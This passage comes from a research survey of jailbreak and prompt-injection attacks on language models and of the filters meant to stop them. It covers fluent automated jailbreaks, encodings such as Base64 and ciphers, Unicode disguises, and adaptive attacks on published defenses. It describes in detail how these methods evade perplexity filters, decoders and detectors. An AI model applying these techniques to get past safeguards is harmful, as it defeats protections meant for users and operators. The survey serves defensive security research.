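A company can instead block prompts it has already seen. Against the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks tested worked less than 10% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of an undisclosed safeguard. When they changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%. Changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. The safeguard seems to have depended partly on the prompts' exact wording.

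### Programs that write readable jailbreaks

In October 2023, two groups published methods for automatically generating readable jailbreaks. Both called their method AutoDAN and gave perplexity filters as a reason for developing it.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a handwritten role-play prompt. A language model writes variations, and the search keeps and combines those that bring the target model closest to complying. A filter on the whole prompt reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 39% on Vicuna-7B and from 45% to zero on Llama-2-7B, while AutoDAN's rates stayed at 98% and 61%. AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per request, compared with 15 for GCG.

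In this comparison, fluency did not make the attack less successful, but the attack relied partly on a prompt written by people. That prompt alone succeeded 34% of the time on Vicuna. It almost always failed alone on Llama 2, but using it as the starting point for a basic version of the search still raised the success rate from 27% to 42%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present *AutoDAN*, an attack that needs no handwritten prompt. It builds a suffix one token at a time, choosing tokens that are both likely in context and useful for the attack. They also wanted it to get around blocklists, which can cover handwritten jailbreaks because these are few and publicly posted.

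On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary user prompts was 126. A perplexity filter that flagged 10% of ordinary prompts reduced GCG's success rate from 96% to zero. A version of GCG that also tried to keep perplexity low succeeded 21% of the time against the filter. AutoDAN succeeded 88% of the time with or without it, and reducing that rate below 60% would have required flagging more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

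Without a filter, AutoDAN's fluent suffixes succeeded eight percentage points less often than GCG's, but they transferred better to models the attacker couldn't inspect. AutoDAN suffixes made on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 66% of the time, compared with 17% for GCG's. Many AutoDAN suffixes set the request in a fictional world or asked for the answer in another language or a special format. The search had no handwritten jailbreaks to copy, so it apparently independently found some of the same weaknesses that people had.

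Both groups measured perplexity over a long stretch of text, so their results don't conflict with the *LatentBreak* test, in which a windowed filter stopped AutoDAN.

Chao, Robey and colleagues developed PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) because writing jailbreaks by hand is slow and GCG needs hundreds of thousands of queries to produce uninterpretable text. They tested PAIR against a perplexity filter only as a check on the finished method. On Vicuna-13B, the filter reduced PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81% and GCG's from 56% to 3%.

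PAIR found a jailbreak for Vicuna in 34 seconds on average, for about three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialized processor. The attacking model used three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play alone found 82 jailbreaks for the 100 requests, compared with 88 for all three together. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2.

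Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, studied what ordinary users might do without technical knowledge. They trained a model to reword requests using 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as citing an expert or appealing to emotion. With ten rounds of all 40 techniques, or up to 400 prompts per request, they succeeded on at least 92% of 50 requests with each of Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a shorter test of three rounds, the method never worked on Claude 1 or Claude 2.

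They left out perplexity filters because their prompts were already fluent, but they tested defenses that change the prompt. The table shows the success rates.

| Defense | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Retokenization | 24% | 62% | 76% |
| Random character changes, as in SmoothLLM | 92% | 76–88% | 80–86% |

Paraphrasing and retokenization helped most on the weakest model. Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models understand altered text better, so the persuasion still works. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, these defenses will become less useful as models improve.

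### JailbreakBench

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested the same defenses against suffixes and fluent prompts, using 100 harmful requests and four attacks. The suffixes came from GCG and the model-written prompts from PAIR. The handwritten prompt was AIM, a popular role-play template from early 2023. The fourth attack, "Prompt with RS", places an optimized suffix inside a long handwritten template.

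Two of the five defenses were new to the comparison. One replaced each word with a synonym 5% of the time, and the other deleted words that weren't in an English dictionary. The table gives success rates on Vicuna-13B.

| Defense | GCG | AIM | PAIR | Template with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 69% | 89% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 90% | 69% | 88% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 73% | 55% | 68% |
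| Erase-and-check | 17% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Synonyms | 11% | 17% | 22% | 2% |
| Dictionary words only | 18% | 89% | 61% | 91% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the GCG prompts and none of the fluent ones. It also missed the suffix inside the template, probably because the long ordinary text around it lowered the average perplexity. Deleting non-dictionary words had similar results. An attacker who knew about either defense could have used AIM, which had been public for months before GCG.

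Erase-and-check and synonyms don't fit this pattern. Erase-and-check used Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognize harmful content, to inspect each shortened prompt. Fluent prompts contain no suffix to erase, so Llama Guard probably recognized many of them by their meaning. The benchmark didn't test Llama Guard without erasing, so its results can't separate the effect of erasing from that of Llama Guard. Pratap and colleagues found no such benefit from erase-and-check in their audit.

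The synonym result is more surprising, since a reworded role-play prompt should still mean the same thing. A synonym may sometimes have replaced an important word in the request and spoiled the answer. The handwritten template may also have depended on particular phrases chosen through many rounds of trial and error. In either case, an attacker could try other wordings against the defense. Small word changes helped the attacker in the ChatGPT test, perhaps because they made known prompts harder to recognize.

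All of these tests were static, and Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues describe the rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They also checked how often Vicuna and Llama 2 refused 100 harmless requests on the same topics. The defenses didn't raise the refusal rate much, but the researchers consider this only a quick check. It also doesn't measure whether the defenses made the answers worse.

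The results for commercial models need more caution. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 71% to 17% with the perplexity filter, but the filter had no effect on Vicuna and lowered the rate on GPT-4 only from 34% to 30%. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two measurements. The researchers saw GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models drop to about 5% after they published their prompts, and suspected safety patches.

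Filtering suffixes can be worthwhile for a model like Llama 2. Even with no defense, PAIR and AIM never succeeded on it, but the template with a suffix succeeded 90% of the time. A filter that reliably caught the suffix would have left an attacker with much weaker options among these four attacks, but the benchmark's filter reduced that attack's success rate only to 73%.

Pratap and colleagues' audit of newer models supports the same conclusion, since most of the models refused every fluent prompt without any added defense. An attacker's gain from switching to plain wording therefore depends mostly on the model's refusal training.

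### The price of fluency

A filter hinders attackers only if fluent prompts are sometimes less effective than optimized ones. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues tested this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by adapting five attacks to the same fluency limit.

They measured fluency by how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The probability of a token w after a token v is

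P(w | v) = count of "v w" / count of "v"

If "good" occurred 1,000 times and "good morning" 50 times, the probability of "morning" after "good" would be 0.05. The filter looks at eight tokens at a time, which make seven pairs, and computes

PPL = (1/P₁ · 1/P₂ · … · 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A prompt passes only if every window scores below 38,276, a threshold the researchers chose so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The calculation is fast because it needs only a table of counts.

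The table shows average success rates on ten open models, each tested with 300 harmful requests and a system prompt that told it to be safe.

| Attack | Type | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with suffix | Hybrid | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Optimized suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Evolved role-play | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Model-written | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Suffix of likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

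Without adaptation, the filter reduced the success of GCG and the template attack to almost zero. After adaptation, both still did better on average than the attacks designed to be fluent. This is evidence that a filter does not force attackers to write like people. Several fluent attacks also did worse than in their developers' own tests. PAIR, for example, succeeded 17% of the time on Vicuna-13B under the limit, compared with 88% in its original test, though the two studies used different requests, system prompts and judges.

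The lead of optimized attacks is less clear than it appears from the averages. The strongest attack owes part of its success to its handwritten template. GCG, which has no template, did better than AutoDAN on six models and worse on four. PAIR and AutoDAN also relied on Mixtral, an open model from 2023, to do the writing. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a comparison using current ones could give a different result. But a more capable model isn't always a better attacker. In PAIR's own tests, GPT-3.5 did worse than the much smaller Vicuna, perhaps because of GPT-3.5's safety training.

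The limit is also a weak definition of fluency. A phrase like "in the end of a good time to" contains only common word pairs but makes no sense as a whole. The test therefore measures how hard it is to get past this filter, which is easier than writing something a person would find natural.

With a stricter threshold that let only 95% of ordinary text through, the template attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B, but a service using that threshold would reject far more harmless text. Even the looser filter rejected 69% of the researchers' requests when they were translated into Finnish, 52% in Polish and 29% in German, compared with only 0.3% in English.

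Boreiko and colleagues also returned to a question that Jain and colleagues had left open in 2023, which was whether a better search could get past a windowed filter based on a language model. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the template attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with one. The rate was 62% for both the pair-counting filter and the language-model filter, but the computation differed:

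| Filter | Median computation per attack |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Pair counts | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Language model, windowed | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations |

With the language-model filter in place, the attack took about seven times as much computation. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would still need only about four minutes. The researchers argue that such a defense gives a false sense of security, because it makes the attack slower to find without making the model more robust. But the filter did stop some attacks, and its threshold was looser than the one in Jain and colleagues' test. The result shows that a windowed filter can be beaten at a tolerable false positive rate, but it doesn't show that every setting fails.

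### What the attacker has to preserve

A malware author can disguise a program's code but has to keep the program working, so antivirus software can look at how it behaves instead. A jailbreaker can use any text that gets a useful answer from the model, and so can change the request's tone, setting, supposed purpose and length all at once. The resulting prompts may have nothing in common except the answer they are meant to produce, so a normalizer can't reduce them all to one form by reversing a known set of changes.

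The need for a relevant answer does limit the attacker, however. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that a harmful response isn't a successful jailbreak if it strays too far from the original request. An attacker who disguises a question as a general discussion may get only a general discussion back. When Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 responses by hand, they too counted a jailbreak as successful only if the response was both harmful and relevant.

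Checking whether a jailbreak worked is harder than checking whether a program runs. In JailbreakBench, matching responses against a list of refusal phrases agreed with human experts on only 56% of 300 examples, while the best language model judge agreed on about 91%. An automated attack that uses a poor judge may stop at a useless answer. This is less of a problem for a person who wants one particular answer and can read it.

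An attacker needs a relevant answer, so harmful content that doesn't appear in the prompt has to appear in the response, where defenders can look for it. Back-translation therefore starts from the model's answer, whereas an input preprocessor examines only the prompt, where a skilled attacker has the most freedom.

### Whether attackers moved

The benchmarks show that attackers could avoid a suffix filter by using fluent prompts, but not how many did. The clearest evidence that fluent prompts were a response to filters comes from researchers, since both AutoDAN groups cite the perplexity defenses published weeks earlier. PAIR's prompts and the persuasion prompts passed the same filters, but their developers made them readable for other reasons.

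In recorded cases outside research, people mainly moved from one fluent prompt to another. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had blocked it, while newer families kept appearing. The average length of shared jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI also released updated versions of ChatGPT. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, and one family took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid detection.

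These are reactions to refusal training and blocking, and there is no sign that suffix filters caused them. The collection also ends only a few months after researchers proposed the first such filters. A perplexity filter would have blocked a method that the people in the collection mostly weren't using.

Attackers who run automated searches have more reason to change method, particularly against a model like Llama 2 that resists ordinary role-play. To find out whether they do, researchers would need a company's records of what the same accounts sent before and after the company installed a filter, and none of these studies had access to such records.

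## Encoded requests and the limits of decoding them, 2023–2026

An encoded request, unlike a fluent jailbreak, has a plain version for a filter to recover. If the filter can decode the request, it can check it as if the attacker had written it openly. To stop all such attacks, however, the filter must be able to decode every form of text that the model can read.

Attackers use three main kinds of disguise. Ciphers and standard encodings replace the letters of a request. Look-alike and invisible characters change the stored text but leave it looking normal on screen. Translation puts the request into a language that rarely appears in refusal training, such as Zulu.

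### Why models answer encoded requests

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the explanation that NIST lists as mismatched generalization. A model's initial training covers a vast range of text, probably including a good deal of Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 ordinary characters. The model learns to read Base64 without being deliberately taught to. Refusal training probably contains no text this unnatural, so the model may understand an encoded request without recognizing that it should refuse.

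The researchers tested 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The table shows how often two leading models of early 2023 gave an on-topic answer. ROT13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 3% |
| Base64, with a plain answer | 9% | 0% |
| Base64, with the answer also in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
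| Base64 plus instructions that discourage refusal | 56% | 66% |

Encoding only the request in Base64 had little effect; GPT-4 answered three requests and Claude answered none. When the answer was also in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 and Claude 12. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, and that encoding the answer weakens this cue.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, was safer against Base64-encoded requests because it usually couldn't read them. Only 3% of its replies were on topic, and 91% were unclear. The researchers therefore expected new abilities to create new weaknesses. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards should be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

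The evidence for their explanation is indirect, because they couldn't inspect how the companies had trained these models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are not well enough understood. The retokenization experiments of Wolf and colleagues support it more directly, since splitting text into unusual tokens weakened the model's refusal signal more than its grasp of the topic. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea by combining attack techniques that a model can resist individually.

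### Cleaning up characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, contains many letters that look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers, so a filter searching for an English word will miss it if one letter is Cyrillic. Unicode also contains invisible characters, which can split a word without changing how it looks.

*Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's normalization forms, which handle two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence treats "é" as the same whether it is stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants such as the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting. Neither covers look-alikes from different alphabets, because they are different letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, therefore adds a table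 of look-alikes.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested such cleaning with nine detectors of AI-written text, which the same disguises can mislead. After the researchers inserted invisible characters, one detector attributed 98% of human-written documents to AI. Cleaning returned the rate to 1% and restored 97% of the altered documents exactly. There are finitely many invisible characters, so a filter can block this attack by deleting all of them.

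Look-alikes were harder to remove, though a table of 47 pairs, chosen to match the attack, returned detection to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Unicode's full list of 1,861 substitutions for basic Latin characters removed 98% of the look-alikes, compared with 62% for the short table. But the full list also altered 15% of ordinary documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine detectors then wrongly flagged more human writing. One reason is that the full list merges characters that merely resemble each other, such as capital I and lowercase L.

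When the researchers replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, cleaning restored none of the original words, and the detection rate of one of the best detectors fell from 74% to 30%. Cleaning could not reverse these substitutions because a synonym is an ordinary word, and nothing marks it as a replacement.

The tests used only English text, which cleaning damages least. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would ruin a Russian message unless the filter applied it only to words that mix alphabets. *Institutional Books* (2026) notes that an invisible space marks possible word breaks in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese. Other invisible characters join several emoji into one. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends removing the specific patterns attackers use instead of whole categories of characters, whereas *DeBERTa-ConPara* removes the entire category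 of formatting characters.

Cleaning can also damage mathematics and code. Compatibility normalization turns 10² into 102, and collapsing repeated spaces breaks Python programs, which depend on indentation. One solution is to clean only a copy. The *Institutional Books* project uses its harshest normalization to find duplicate passages and never shows the result to readers. A prompt filter could likewise inspect a cleaned copy while the model receives the original, but then the filter and the model may process different text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the two versions and raising an alert if cleaning has removed control or formatting characters.

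### Decoding and translating known formats

Cleaning characters doesn't decode Base64, which uses only ordinary characters. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an input scanner for AI payment agents caught look-alike characters, invisible characters and text in several languages, but would need separate decoders for Base64 and URL encoding. Because an attacker can also put one encoding inside another, the paper proposes, but didn't test, decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning every intermediate version. The 2005 malware normalizer similarly unpacked programs layer by layer.

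Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, put a decoder in front of Llama Guard, which then judges the decoded prompt. The decoder works in three steps:

1. It tries to read the prompt as Base64.
2. If that fails, it identifies the language and translates Zulu into English.
3. If the prompt isn't in Zulu, it tries every possible Caesar cipher, which moves all letters the same number of places, and keeps the version that looks like English.

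The researchers also trained a small addition to Llama Guard on examples of ten attacks, including these three disguises. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version blocked.

| Disguise | Llama Guard alone | With decoder and training |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Across all ten attacks, Llama Guard alone blocked 57.7%. Adding the decoder raised this to 76.2%, training the guard on encoded examples raised it to 92.3%, and doing both raised it to 94.1%. The decoder therefore added less than two points to the trained guard's rate. But the training and test sets contained the same kinds of attack applied to many of the same requests, so the trained guard's high rate is weak evidence of how well it would block encodings it wasn't trained on.

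The decoder's result without training is easier to interpret. If the decoder affected only the three disguises, its average gain of 18.6 points across ten attacks amounts to about 62 points per disguise, which would raise Llama Guard's average on them from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard blocked 82% of the same requests in plain English, so the decoder would have recovered most of the protection the guard could offer.

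A filter can handle every Caesar cipher by trying all 25 shifts. If an attacker instead rearranges the alphabet in any order, there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible ciphers, which is too many to try. Codebreakers can often solve these from letter frequencies when the message is long enough, but the filter would need a separate method for that, and another for each further kind of cipher.

DecipherGuard wrongly blocked 1.1% of 2,000 harmless prompts in plain English, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard alone. The test left out programmers who paste in encoded data and customers who write in Zulu, the people most likely to trigger the decoder. The additional training also used only harmful examples, so the guard may have learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of harm.

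Translating requests before the guard checks them has other drawbacks. The prototype sent text to Google's translation service, although the researchers wanted a system that kept customer data inside the company. They recommend a local translation model for real use. They didn't measure the delay that decoding and translation add. A mistranslation could also make the guard judge a different request from the one the user wrote.

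### Detecting encoded text without reading it

A filter can also block encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, calculate the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have single tokens for common words but split unfamiliar strings into short pieces. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 tokens after a Caesar cipher (2.1 characters per token).

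One study applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts and flagged any text that averaged fewer than 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer. This separated plain from encoded prompts with more than 99% accuracy and worked on texts of only about three tokens. For partly encoded prompts, the study proposes checking a few tokens at a time. The method needs almost no extra computation because the software has to split the prompt into tokens anyway.

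The filter worked poorly on Chinese and Arabic because ordinary text in those languages also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokenizer to recognize such scripts so the filter can treat them separately, but they didn't test disguised text in those scripts. Languages in the Latin alphabet that are rare in a tokenizer's training data may also cause false alarms. None of the seven prompt collections focuses on code or mathematics, which contain many short symbols.

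Blocking all encoded text resembles the antivirus practice of treating packing as suspicious. It covers ciphers that the filter can't decode, but it also blocks harmless encoded text. An attacker who knows about the block can choose an encoding made of ordinary words. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) includes one that hides a message in lines of poetry, which would probably have a normal number of characters per token.

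### Why no list of encodings is complete

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user and a capable model can agree on encodings that no filter has on its list. Suppose a school's chatbot is allowed to say "The library closes at five" but not "The answer is B". A pupil tells it to swap the two sentences. A filter that sees only "The library closes at five" can't tell whether the chatbot has given library hours or a quiz answer.

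Their proof extends this to all possible outputs. Take any set of permitted outputs and an equally large set of forbidden ones. Some reversible encoding g pairs them off, so that for each permitted output x in the set there is a forbidden output y with

g(y) = x

If the user can reverse an encoding, text encoded with it conveys the prohibited content, and the filter should block it. The filter has no information about which encodings the user can reverse, so it has to block everything or allow everything.

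This theorem assumes that the filter sees only the output. In the example, a filter that also read the prompt would see the pupil's instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equivalent theorem for inputs and rely instead on Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property. A prompt can contain a program for decoding the rest of the prompt, so in the worst case the only way to recover the request is to run the program. Like the undecidability proofs about malware, this argument strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede this, but cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard when memory is limited.

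The theorem also assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes. Most encodings in the proof are far too complicated to describe, because there are N! ways to rearrange N sentences, and specifying an arbitrary one takes about as much text as writing out all N sentences. So an attacker can use only encodings that fit into a prompt and that the model can apply reliably. In the fine-tuning study, a 70-billion-parameter model couldn't produce harmful answers in two of the more secure ciphers, even after training on them.

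Tools weaken this limit because a model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. *Reverse CAPTCHA* found that models with access to tools could decode instructions hidden in invisible characters, which they could otherwise ignore. The highest compliance rates, between 69% and 100%, required hints in the prompt about how to decode the text, and a filter could look for those hints.

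Finally, the theorem rules out only a perfect filter. A sentence about library hours rarely hides another message, and a school can accept that small risk. The argument does show that adding decoders can't make a filter catch every encoded request, because an attacker can always invent another encoding. It gives no estimate of how many such encodings are practical. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat this as a computer security problem and also use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

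### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider inputs directly. They assume that a filter has to run much faster than the model, since a company with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. Their proof then uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. A standard version asks for

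r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33. A solver squares 2 ten times, taking the remainder each time, and arrives at 16. The puzzle's author knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can use (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The remainder of 2¹⁰ divided by 20 is 4, so the answer is simply 2⁴ = 16. With very large numbers, the shortcut still takes little time, while the solver seems to have no alternative to doing all t steps in order. Extra processors don't help.

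In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted request looks like the random data that text generators use to choose among likely words. The attacker runs a text generator with the encrypted request in place of that data, which produces a prompt that looks ordinary and harmless. The model recovers the encrypted request from the prompt's words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

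The conclusion depends on time-lock puzzles being as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, and on a large variety of innocent prompts among which to hide the encoded messages. The most restrictive condition is that the model must have been built to look for such messages. The theorem is that some models can't be protected by a faster filter, which is a much weaker claim than that none can. Ball and colleagues call their model contrived, but note that attacks on cryptographic systems have often started as artificial examples. The result is a stronger warning about a model that its operator doesn't trust than about an ordinary chatbot.

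A filter that rewrites prompts might destroy the hidden data by changing a few words. Ball and colleagues show that such a filter can also fail if it makes only changes that a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in generated text, can survive. No known watermark provably survives every rewording, so a thorough paraphrase may still destroy the data.

### The comparison with packed malware

The time-lock argument describes an attack that closely resembles malware unpacking slowly to outlast an emulator. A prompt filter has to finish in a fraction of the time the model spends on its answer, so an attacker can hide content by making it take more computation to decode than the filter has time for. Longer checks help against a fixed delay, but the attacker can increase the delay.

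Decoding prompts is harder than unpacking malware in one respect. A packed program usually contains its own unpacking routine, so an emulator can restore the code even if the emulator's designers have never seen the packer. An encoded request needs no such routine, because the model can already decode it. The filter must therefore be able to decode whatever the model can, which is why Wei and colleagues want safeguards to be as capable as the model.

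A chatbot's developer can wait until the model has processed the request, then check its answer or internal activations, just as some antivirus tools wait for a program to unpack itself.

### Checking the answer or using the model's own decoding

An output filter can judge a plain-language answer no matter how the attacker disguised the request. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, even when they are more powerful than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognize. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to see.

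An attacker can respond by asking for an encoded answer, a tactic that made Base64 attacks much more effective in the 2023 tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines an output filter with an input filter trained to block attempts to set up coded communication. This addresses the gap in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, because the output filter can't recognize a private code but the input filter may detect the user's explanation of it. The input filter could still miss an explanation that is itself in code. The training data for both filters includes translations, paraphrases, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these. Blocking coded communication may also inconvenience people who want help with puzzles or cryptography lessons.

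The fine-tuning study tested ways to use the model's own understanding to detect harmful requests. The attacker in this study uses a company's customization service to teach the model a cipher, then sends harmful requests in it. The researchers trained a probe to recognize harmful requests from the model's internal values. They also asked the customized model and, separately, a Claude model to judge the requests, with instructions to reject encrypted messages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each monitor detected in three ciphers left out of the probe's training.

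| Monitor | Hidden in poetry | Rearranged alphabet | Letters replaced by grid positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 80.7% | 100% | 100% |
| The customized model | 88.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 99.3% | 96.8% | 99.5% |

The moderation tool, which examines only the text, was useless. The probe's training data included related versions of the first two ciphers but nothing like the third. When the researchers trained the probe only on plain text, it did poorly on new ciphers, but adding one cipher family to the training data greatly improved it. This suggests that a safeguard doesn't need examples of every encoding if it can use what the model has already decoded. Such a safeguard falls outside Ball and colleagues' theorem, which concerns filters with no access to the model's internals.

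However, every encrypted request in the test was harmful. A probe that reacted to any cipher would have done just as well, so the results don't show that this one detected the harmful content under the encryption. The test also didn't include attackers who adapt to the probe.

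## Adaptive evaluations and deployed safeguards, 2025–2026

By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new image defenses against adaptive attacks. Five years later, most people proposing language model defenses still tested them with old attack prompts or with general-purpose search programs given little compute. In "The Attacker Moves Second", published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Around the same time, AI companies were adding trained classifiers to protect their models and paying outsiders to try to bypass them.

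### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Three of the 12 defenses add instructions or markers to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four place a separate detector before or after the model, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Ten of the tests covered prompt injection and two covered jailbreaks.

Every attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the best ones to propose more. The gradient attack used GCG to choose changes to the text. The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite promising earlier texts and another language model to rate the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. In the reinforcement learning attack, a model wrote a text, received the target's response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. Training then made it more likely to write the kinds of text that had scored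 well. For the fourth attack, more than 500 people competed in an online contest for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace and travel tasks in which a model reads messages and uses tools such as email. Spotlighting, a defense that works by prompting, marks part of the prompt with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat it. Prompt sandwiching, another prompting defense, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attack text succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, while their own search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

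The table shows results for these two defenses, four detectors (PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard), and MELON, which uses a hidden check. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of queries excludes cases where the search never succeeded.

| Defense | Fixed text | Search attack | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
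| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a static test on that model would have made any defense look perfect. The 1% figure for Spotlighting is low for a similar reason. It appears to come from a model trained to resist injections, on which the fixed text worked only 5% of the time without Spotlighting.

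GPT-5 Mini is another exception to the rate of more than 95%. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on it from 75% to 47%. The researchers believe a larger budget would overcome this, but they didn't test one.

On Gemini, the search got past three of the four detectors at least 90% of the time. It got past PIGuard 71% of the time, but the system with PIGuard completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. A company would have to make PIGuard less strict before using it, and it might then stop fewer attacks. The attack still needed few queries against every defense, with the median on Gemini rising from 13 to at most 46.

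MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, the retrieved text probably caused it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Keeping the design secret would have prevented only a small part of the attacks.

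The human contestants defeated every defense they faced, though MELON made their task harder on some models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On one setting of GPT-5, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON, at 2.4% compared with 1.9%. These percentages are rough, because contestants decided how often to submit and earned more points for shortening a text that already worked.

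The search and human attackers both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on each. This comparison favors people, because many of them tried each combination while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29, and one of them did better than the search, with a 75% success rate.

### Adaptive tests of preprocessing itself

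None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested is a perplexity filter, a paraphraser or a retokenizer. Spotlighting comes closest, but the version they describe adds delimiters and an instruction without changing the text between the delimiters. Their results therefore don't directly show how well defenses that rewrite the input would do.

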